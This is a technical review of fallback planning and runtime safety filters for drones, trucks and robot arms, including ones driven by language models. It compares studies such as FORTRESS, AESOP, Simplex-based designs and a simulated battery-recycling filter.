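Ganai and colleagues compared three planners on a simulated drone that had to land on a city roof. Some of the roofs had people, fire engines, cars or traffic cones on them. FORTRESS found a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. In the remaining cases, every roof had something unsafe on it.

The other two planners did worse. The one based on AESOP kept 2 metres from physical objects but ignored what they were, so some of its plans led close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. The other adapted Safe-Lang, in which a person tells the robot in words what to avoid. Ganai and colleagues replaced the person with object-recognition software and kept the drone 4 metres from everything the software detected. This planner often found no path to any roof because it couldn't distinguish harmless objects from dangerous ones.

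All three planners used the same model to find roofs and the same method to plan paths, so the comparison fairly tests whether judging places by their meaning helps. It does not test AESOP's main strength, which is keeping fallback options available while a model answers, because each trial began after the alarm had sounded and no planner had to do this. Safe-Lang might also have done better if a person had given the instructions.

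On the physical drone, FORTRESS took 0.011 seconds to check whether a place was safe and 1.28 seconds on average to plan a path. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would cover about 13 metres in that time, and more if the first place turned out to be unreachable. FORTRESS stores destinations in advance but does not always keep a complete path to one of them ready, so an alarm could come when no safe path exists. One improvement would be to give its stored destinations to AESOP's planner as recovery sets, after checking that the drone could stay there safely.

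The accuracy of the safety check varied with the embedding model. Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe scenes the check caught and the share of safe scenes it let through. The best embedding model scored 97% on written scenes for boats, 90% on scenes for cars and 90% on data from the four-legged robot. Asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe scored at best 83%, 86% and 87%, respectively.

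But a different embedding model performed best in each test. Voyage AI's model, the best on boats, caught only 59% of the unsafe scenes around the four-legged robot, where the best embedding model, Qwen2, caught 82%. The language model o4-mini caught all of them, but it also flagged 30% of the safe scenes and took about 2.7 seconds per answer. FORTRESS could use a language model like o4-mini during normal flight to check each landing place before storing it, and use the embedding model to check the path after an alarm.

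In the one physical demonstration that Ganai and colleagues describe, the drone chose among five model buildings to land on. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, one had a rooftop car park with two vehicles, one had a garden, and one was empty. The drone landed on the building with the garden, which was a sensible choice, but the demonstration was only one flight.

### What each guarantee assumes

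All three systems come with mathematical proofs, but each proof depends on assumptions that the software cannot fully check during operation.

| System | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback-Safe MPC | The machine stays within its limits with at least a stated probability | The recovery sets are safe, the raw measurements are accurate, the wind stays within its bound, and conditions resemble the calibration runs |
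| AESOP | The machine stays within its limits and reaches the fallback that the language model chooses | The recovery sets are safe, the answer arrives within K steps, and the machine moves as its model predicts |
| FORTRESS | The machine follows its planned path to the goal and keeps clear of every marked danger | The planner has found a path, the machine follows it closely enough, the markings include every real danger, and the machine can stay at the goal |

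In the proofs, each recovery set is safe by definition. If a car park on the list has caught fire, AESOP can land the drone there and still satisfy its theorem. A language model might notice the fire and choose the field instead, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

The limit on delay is easier to check because engineers can measure the delay. AESOP's limit covers 95% of answers, so one in 20 would arrive too late, and a network fault could delay several in a row. A higher limit makes late answers rarer, but the planner must then keep the recovery paths identical for longer, which forces the drone to fly more slowly or drop some of its fallbacks. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives.

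Small errors in the machine's movement are easier to allow for. FORTRESS's proof deals with a drone that drifts slightly off its path and with straight lines that cut across the edge of a danger zone between two safe points. Suppose that a drone must stay 1.5 metres from a ladder, can drift 10 centimetres off course, and plans with a margin of 20 centimetres. Pythagoras' theorem then limits the distance between planned points to

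2 × √(1.7² − 1.6²) ≈ 1.15 metres

The physical drone planned in steps of 0.1 metres, well below this limit. Effects missing from the model can cause larger errors. AESOP's model left out the way air pushes back on a drone close to a surface, which contributed to a small upward jump as the physical drone was about to land on the blue box.

The least certain of these assumptions concerns FORTRESS's markings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of such methods, notes that FORTRESS considers a new fallback safe if it is not close to a known failure state. FORTRESS doesn't mark a danger that resembles nothing on the list or that the recognition software fails to detect, so the planner has no mark to avoid. Longer lists generally helped, and accuracy largely held steady as Ganai and colleagues increased the number of listed dangers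 from one to 50. They acknowledge that FORTRESS uses a fixed distance around each danger, without adjusting for wind or moving objects.

### Later designs and a fallback for trucks

Some later systems have a default action for when the model answers late. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes one such system for ships. After an anomaly alert, a vision-language model receives a camera image with numbered manoeuvres drawn on it and returns one number. If the call times out or the answer is invalid, the ship holds its position and the software notifies the remote operators. Holding position is sensible in open water but a poor choice in the path of a ferry, so the system also needs to check the default against the traffic.

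Another approach is to make a late answer usable. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, the drone returns to the point where it took the picture before making the turn the model recommended. The advice then fits the drone's position again, but it may still be out of date if something in the scene has moved.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a check after the model's choice. A vision-language model picks a type of recovery manoeuvre for a car, and software searches for suitable settings and verifies the resulting paths before the car follows one. If the check rejects them, the model receives the reasons and has to pick a different type. If the search fails, the car brakes conservatively. The check can catch physically unsafe choices, which AESOP avoids by preparing the paths beforehand. But each new attempt takes time. If the model needed 2 seconds per attempt, a car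 travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 60 metres during three attempts before it began to brake, unless it slowed down while it searched.

*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) concerns vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. Before starting a task, the robot generates images of the stages it expects to pass through. If it goes off course, it selects one of these images and steers back towards that stage. Like AESOP, this method prepares the options before trouble starts, but its aim is to finish the task. A stage that was safe to return to at the start may also no longer be safe when the robot selects it.

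*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains the fallback into the model. The method first checks that holding still is an appropriate response, then teaches it alongside the ordinary tasks. This avoids the delay of consulting a second model, but the fallback and the normal behaviour share one network, so the same unfamiliar image could make both fail.

Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, says it also plans its fallbacks in advance, though its account mentions no language model. Duvallet writes in *Fallback*, a post on the company's website, that the planner prepares a fallback path as well as the normal one. If the truck develops a serious fault, such as a damaged sensor or a flat tyre, a controller on a dedicated safety computer switches to the fallback path. The software continuously checks more than 1,000 components for such faults.

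This description comes from the company itself. Duvallet writes that Kodiak tests its fallbacks in simulation and by deliberately causing faults on a test track, but gives no results. The principle is sound, because the truck chooses where to stop while its sensors still work. However, a truck travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 8 seconds and 104 metres to stop, and a car could pull into the chosen spot in that time. If the fault has disabled the sensors facing the spot, the truck needs others that can still detect the car.

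The fault checks that Duvallet describes also cover only the truck, not the road. If fuel had spilled across the motorway, every component could be working normally, so the truck would switch to its fallback only if the planner recognised the spill or a separate detector like AESOP's raised an alarm.

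## A last check on every command, tested on a battery-recycling robot

Engineers can put one safety filter directly in front of a machine's motors, so that every command has to pass the same check, whether it comes from the planner, a macro, a recovery behaviour, a language model or a human operator. They could instead give each source its own checks, but every extra set is another chance to leave something out.

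### One set of limits for every route

The delivery robot's macro for leaving its dock would now send it into the stairwell. Many times a second, a filter in front of the motors would use the forbidden zone's boundaries and the robot's estimated position to predict where the latest command would take the robot, and block the command if it led into the zone. It would also block such a command from a language model, or from an operator who presses "proceed" without looking.

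The filter needs its own copy of the forbidden zones, so that a recovery behaviour that clears the costmap can't delete them. (Nav2's Collision Monitor is in the right place for this job, but it works only from current sensor readings.)

Operators sometimes have good reason to overrule a limit, such as when a gate now closes off the stairs. A button that skips the filter would remove all the other limits too. Letting the operator change only that limit, by marking the gate as closed for this trip, is safer because the filter still enforces the rest. An emergency stop, however, should have its own connection to the motors, because a crashed filter could otherwise block it.

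### The Simplex architecture

The design descends from Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described Simplex as a way to install new control software without shutting down a factory. The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority, which makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the one that still works.

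Simplex instead pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one, and a monitor selects which of them commands the machine. The monitor can also return control to the complex controller once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives Auto GCAS as an example of how simple the verified controller can be. It uses a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from hitting the ground.

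Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with an example about sorting a list. Engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one, which they can still use under supervision. Verified software lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct no matter what replaces the fast program, even a human.

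One check can therefore cover operators as well as software. Sha also describes a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

Checking a steering command is harder than checking a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Simplex does an easier check, on whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it could, Simplex allows the complex controller's command without proof that it is correct.

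A safety filter runs a similar check on each command, but may correct the command instead of changing controllers. Near a limit, the filter can "chatter", or switch rapidly between intervening and not intervening. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites this problem in presenting Simplex as an alternative for machines with limited computing power.

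### Why the switch has to come early

Sha and colleagues defined a safety margin in 1995 as the shortest distance between normal operation and an accident, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. But distance alone doesn't account for speed, so *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) instead uses a recovery set, the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the machine is still in that set.

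The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. A warehouse robot that travels at 3 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.3 metres between checks. A monitor that switches to braking only when a wall is less than 1.5 metres away would do nothing at 1.6 metres. By the next check the wall is 1.3 metres away, and the robot hits it at about 1.1 metres per second even with full braking. The monitor should therefore switch at 1.8 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general method, which shrinks the recovery set by the furthest the machine's state could change in one time step.

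Aircraft can't stop in flight, so the complex controller has to hold the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the backup can keep it stable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747.

A larger margin makes a late switch less likely but interrupts more commands that would have been harmless. The backup also matters, because a monitor can switch in time and still hand control to a routine that does the wrong thing.

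### A hazard that needs two terminals

A safety filter that rejects a command must still send the motors another one, so it needs its own fallback. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests what that fallback should be.

A robot that takes apart old batteries may carry metal objects past charged cells. An object can cause a short circuit if it bridges both terminals, but not if it is near only one. Cao and colleagues counted an episode as hazardous if the robot's load came within 20 mm of both terminals at the same time.

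The experiments ran entirely in simulation, without a physical robot or an electrical model of a short circuit. A vision-language-action model called OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm, which carried a grocery item that stood in for a metal part. In the main test, the terminals were 50 mm apart. They sat between the places where the arm picked up the item and put it down, at the height at which the arm carried it. Each filter ran for 192 episodes, and the starting conditions were the same for every filter.

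Cao and colleagues deliberately made this layout dangerous. When they instead put a pair of terminals 72 mm apart at bench height, the load passed above them and never came within 35 mm of both. The hazard rates below therefore don't predict how often a recycling robot would cause a short circuit.

### Three tests and four responses

The filter predicted the load's position three control steps ahead and applied one of three tests:

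- The both-terminals test rejects a command if the load would come within a set margin of both terminals. It matches the physical hazard most closely.
- The either-terminal test rejects a command if the load would come within the margin of even one terminal. It is a conventional keepout zone around each.
- The combined test uses a larger margin for both terminals together and a smaller one for each terminal alone.

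For example, suppose the load is 8 mm from one terminal and 40 mm from the other. A test that blocks commands only when the load is within 20 mm of both terminals allows this, but a test that blocks them when the load is within 10 mm of either terminal does not. If the load is 15 mm from each terminal, the first test blocks the command and the second allows it.

When a test rejected a command, the filter responded in one of four ways:

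- Holding removed the commanded movement, so the load stayed where it was.
- Retreat moved the load in the permitted direction that gained the most clearance.
- Barrier projection looked for the smallest change to the command that would leave enough clearance.
- Sampled search tried a fixed list of alternatives, from slightly altered commands to a full escape, and used the first that passed.

Barrier projection solves

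minimise |u′ − u|², subject to h(u′) ≥ (1 − α)h₀

where u is the original command and u′ the corrected one. Here h(u′) is the clearance beyond the filter's margin after the corrected command, h₀ is that clearance now, and α is the share of it that one command may use up. Cao and colleagues solved this approximately. In 9% of interventions no direction met the condition, and the filter held the load still.

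### What each response did

| Test | Response | Tasks completed | Hazardous episodes | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 44.8% | 26.9% | None |
| Both terminals, 20 mm | Hold | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| | Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| | Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| | Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |
| Either terminal, 10 mm | Hold | 14.6% | 4.7% | 21.2% |
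| | Retreat | 44.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| | Barrier projection | 45.3% | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| | Sampled search | 51.6% | 35.9% | 4.0% |
| Combined, 20 mm and 5 mm | Hold | 13.7% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| | Retreat | 43.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| | Barrier projection | 43.8% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| | Sampled search | 39.1% | 16.4% | 3.4% |

Retreat was the best response. It removed more than 90% of the hazard, and the robot completed about as many tasks as it did without a filter. Holding lowered task success by about 30 percentage points compared with retreat and did not make the robot safer. With the both-terminals test, the robot completed 28 of its 192 tasks when it held and 82 when it retreated.

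The filter rejected about ten times as many commands when it held the load as when it retreated, which suggests why holding did so badly. Because holding left the load, and therefore the scene, almost unchanged, OpenVLA probably kept proposing the same forbidden movement. Retreating moved the load to a position from which the model's next command was more likely to pass.

The choice of test mattered much less. Both tests reached a hazard rate of 1.6% once Cao and colleagues chose a suitable margin for each, although at a shared margin of 5 mm the both-terminals test left a rate of 31.2% and the either-terminal test 8.0%. A load on its way to bridging the terminals usually comes close to one of them first, so a wide enough margin around each terminal catches nearly the same movements.

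The exact benefit over no filter is uncertain. In the table, barrier projection lowers the hazard rate by 11 to 16 percentage points, but the comparisons in the text show reductions of only 6 to 10 points, and two of the three are not statistically significant. The two sets of figures probably use different unfiltered runs, because no whole number of hazardous episodes out of 192 comes to 26.9%. Retreat has a large and statistically significant benefit in both sets.

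### Why small corrections left the load near the danger

Barrier projection and sampled search are both designed to change the original command as little as possible. But that command was moving the load towards the terminals, so a slightly corrected version may stop just short of the filter's limit, and the next command then starts from there.

Suppose the load has 10 mm of clearance beyond the margin and α is 0.5. One command may use up half of that, leaving 5 mm. The next may leave 2.5 mm, and the third 1.25 mm. Every command satisfies the rule, but by then a small prediction error is enough for the load to cross the limit. When Cao and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 0.9, the hazard rate with the combined test rose from 10.9% to 17.7%, which fits this explanation.

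The filter's margins added to the problem. The both-terminals test used a margin of 20 mm, the same distance at which an episode counted as hazardous. The either-terminal test used only 10 mm, so it allowed a load to sit 15 mm from both terminals, which already counted as a hazard. Retreat usually moved the load out of this 10–20 mm range, but sampled search could leave it there, which may be why sampled search with that test had a higher hazard rate than no filter.

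The ranking was less clear in other settings. When the battery module's position varied between episodes, the combined test with retreat cut the hazard rate from 11.5% to 0.5%, and task success fell from 75.5% to 70.3%. Sampled search left the hazard rate at 2.6% but kept task success at 74.5%, which might be acceptable if a mistake would only damage a part. Holding cut task success to 54.2%. When another version of the model carried a bowl, the either-terminal test with retreat lowered the hazard rate from the unfiltered 9.4% to 6.2%, but holding and both kinds of small correction left it unchanged.

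Retreating won't suit every machine. Cao and colleagues' filter checked the retreat only against the terminals, so an arm in a real workshop could back into a person. Any response to one hazard therefore has to pass the checks for all the other hazards too.

A fallback can also make progress on the task. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a Simplex-like design whose backup only halts the robot, even when it could drive around the obstacle. Their version searches a few steps ahead for a way to continue the task, and accepts only plans on which the robot could still halt safely at every step. If it finds none, it uses the ordinary backup. Over 13 benchmarks, the trained controller triggered the backup system 76% less often than the next best method. Part of that gain comes from training, since the controller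 learns from the recoveries, whereas the model in the battery test never changed. The safety proof assumes that the system can predict the result of each action exactly.

### A ladder of fallbacks

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a learned model to rank possible actions by expected progress and risk. A separate filter, called a shield, removes every action that breaks a fixed rule about collisions, speed, balance, stopping distance or forbidden areas. The learned model can't override the shield, however confident it is. If the shield removes every action, the robot turns to a "fallback ladder", a set of fallbacks it tries in order.

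| Rung | What the robot does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Brakes with a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance | The robot's weight, grip and sensor coverage match the model used for verification |
| 2. Reverse | Retraces its recorded path to the last place where it had a permitted action | The way back is still clear, and the robot can follow it accurately |
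| 3. Replan | Generates more varied actions over a shorter period and applies the shield again | At least one of the new actions is safe and useful |
| 4. Call a human | Asks for remote driving and saves its sensor data | Someone is available, the connection works, and the person can assess the scene |

During normal operation, the shield permits an action only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards, so the first rung, braking, stays available. A Simplex monitor has to switch early for the same reason. Replanning is also well protected because the new actions go through the shield.

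Zhong and colleagues do not specify whether the shield checks the other two rungs, the reverse manoeuvre and the human's commands. The reverse manoeuvre is a scripted macro, and a trolley may have rolled onto the path since the robot last crossed it. Their proof that every executed action meets the rules covers the normal choice among ranked actions. An engineer who builds this design should send all four rungs through the shield, or two of the routes that most need a check could go unchecked.

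The published tests don't settle how well the ladder works. Zhong and colleagues tested each version of the system only in simulation, for 600 episodes, and reported one overall fallback rate with no results for individual rungs. Without any protection, the robot collided in 18% of episodes and completed 54% of its tasks. With the shield and the ladder, it collided in 4% and completed 55%, but it got stuck in 17% of episodes instead of 12%. Adding the learned ranking lowered the collision rate to 3%, the stuck rate to 9%, and the share of episodes with a fallback from 11% to 8%.

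Zhong and colleagues want researchers to report fallback frequency because a robot that never moves has no collisions. In the battery test, hazard rates alone would make holding look nearly as good as retreat. Reporting how often the robot uses each fallback level would be even more useful. Eighty quick replans and 80 calls to a human give the same fallback rate, but they create very different workloads and expose the robot to different mistakes.

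### Hazards the filter can't express or sense

As Samani and Atkeson point out, a filter blocks only the violations that its model can predict. Cao and colleagues showed this with a monitor that reacted only to physical contact. About two-thirds of the hazardous episodes in that part of the study involved no contact. The monitor intervened on 9.7% of commands but did not lower the hazard rate. It made the robot fail 17 tasks that it would otherwise have completed, and complete only two that it would otherwise have failed.

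Some rules don't depend on distance. A filter that checked only for collisions would have allowed the Waymo in Austin to pass the school bus, because the road ahead was clear. To prevent this, the filter would need a rule about stop arms and a way to detect them. Adding every traffic law and company policy would make the filter as complicated as the planner, but the filter is meant to be simple enough to verify. A reasonable compromise is to have the filter check for the hazards that are most serious and easiest to measure, and enforce the remaining rules another way.

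The filter also depends on accurate measurements. Cao and colleagues gave the either-terminal filter inaccurate distances but still scored hazards from the true ones. Errors in the terminals' positions, typically 20 mm, raised the hazard rate with retreat from 1.6% to 9.4%. Errors half that size in the load's dimensions raised it further, to 12.0%.

A position error can make one terminal appear too close and the other too far, and the filter may still intervene because of the one that appears too close. But if the filter underestimates the load's size by 10 mm, every distance appears 10 mm too large, and the whole 10 mm margin disappears. An engineer who adds margin for sensor error should therefore check whether the errors are independent or all shift the distances in the same direction.

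### When the filter is slow, crashed or skipped

Even a perfect rule has no effect if the software that applies it isn't running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) emphasises that Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and the simple controller run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee, even if engineers have verified both programs.

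Sha lists protection from faults in the complex software as one of three properties that engineers need to verify, along with timing and tolerance of other faults. One of his projects put the simple controller on a programmable chip, where faults in the main operating system can't affect it. Engineers can also design the motors to brake unless the filter sends a fresh approval every cycle. The machine then stops if the filter crashes, but a machine that can't stop safely would need a backup controller instead.

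The shield also has to be fast. In Zhong and colleagues' measurements, it took 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while the complete decision, including the learned ranking, typically took 590 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels about 3 centimetres in 14 milliseconds and 1.2 metres in 590. They therefore keep the shield on the robot and allow the ranking to arrive late. If the ranking is too old, the robot continues without it but still applies the shield.

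A command can also bypass the check and reach the motors. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, shows how easily this happens, although the study was not designed to test safety filters. Joy simulated a robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The language model Llama 3 planned 75 episodes, and a scripted controller planned another 75 under matching conditions. In some episodes, Joy introduced a fault, such as a slipping grip, delayed sensor data or a corrupted plan.

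Llama 3 wrote its plans as text, and a parser checked the format before converting them into commands. When Joy corrupted the text, the parser rejected the plan and the arm stayed still. The language model completed none of these 15 episodes. The scripted controller completed all 15, but only because it created its commands directly, without the parser, so the fault never reached its plans.

The parser responded safely, but it protected only one route. If an engineer had added a rule to it, such as "never reach over the edge of the table", the scripted controller would have ignored that rule. (The fault may also have struck more often than Joy intended. At the lowest setting, each plan had about a 46% chance of corruption, so five failures out of five should happen only about 2% of the time.)

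Another of Joy's faults shifted the arm's target positions by 7 to 26 centimetres after the parser had approved the plan. A filter that checked the final command could have caught the change, which is why the last check belongs close to the motors.

### Testing each route separately

The shifted targets also come closest to measuring harm by route. Neither controller completed any of the 15 episodes with this fault, but their safety records differed. Joy's safety monitor checked for violent collisions and for objects that left the permitted workspace. The scripted controller had safety incidents only at the largest shift, whereas the language model had them at all three sizes.

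This is weak evidence that the language model was more dangerous. Joy ran five episodes at each size, but within each group the block ended up at exactly the same distance from its target in all five, so the repeats add little to a single run. The study also covers only one simulated task and one language model, and neither controller was a fallback that took over from the other. It does show that controllers with equal success rates can differ in safety, so a test that counts only completed tasks isn't enough.

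A comparison of all the routes on one machine would need to record which route produced each command, what the command was before the filter changed it, and what happened next. An overall score for the filter can be misleading. Suppose the planner issues 200 dangerous commands in a test and the filter stops 198, while remote operators issue ten and the filter stops five. The filter has stopped 203 of 210, or about 97%, but it missed half of the operators' dangerous commands, which account for five of the seven that got through. That could happen if operators usually take over in places where the map is wrong, because the filter uses the same map.

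The routes also need different amounts of testing. A macro sends the same commands each time, so engineers can learn a lot from running it once in each of a range of situations. Chen and colleagues note that their language-model fallback varies more in its actions than a stored template does, so it needs repeated runs in the same situation. Operators vary too, and they may behave differently when a filter blocks them. An operator who gets no explanation might keep pressing the button or look for a way to switch the filter off.

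Before measuring anything else, engineers can check whether any route to the motors skips the filter. With the robot's wheels off the ground, they can send the same forbidden command from the planner, each macro, the language model and the operator's console, and confirm that the motors don't execute it. They can then crash the filter on purpose and repeat the test. They need to rerun both tests after any software update that adds a route or changes how commands reach the motors.
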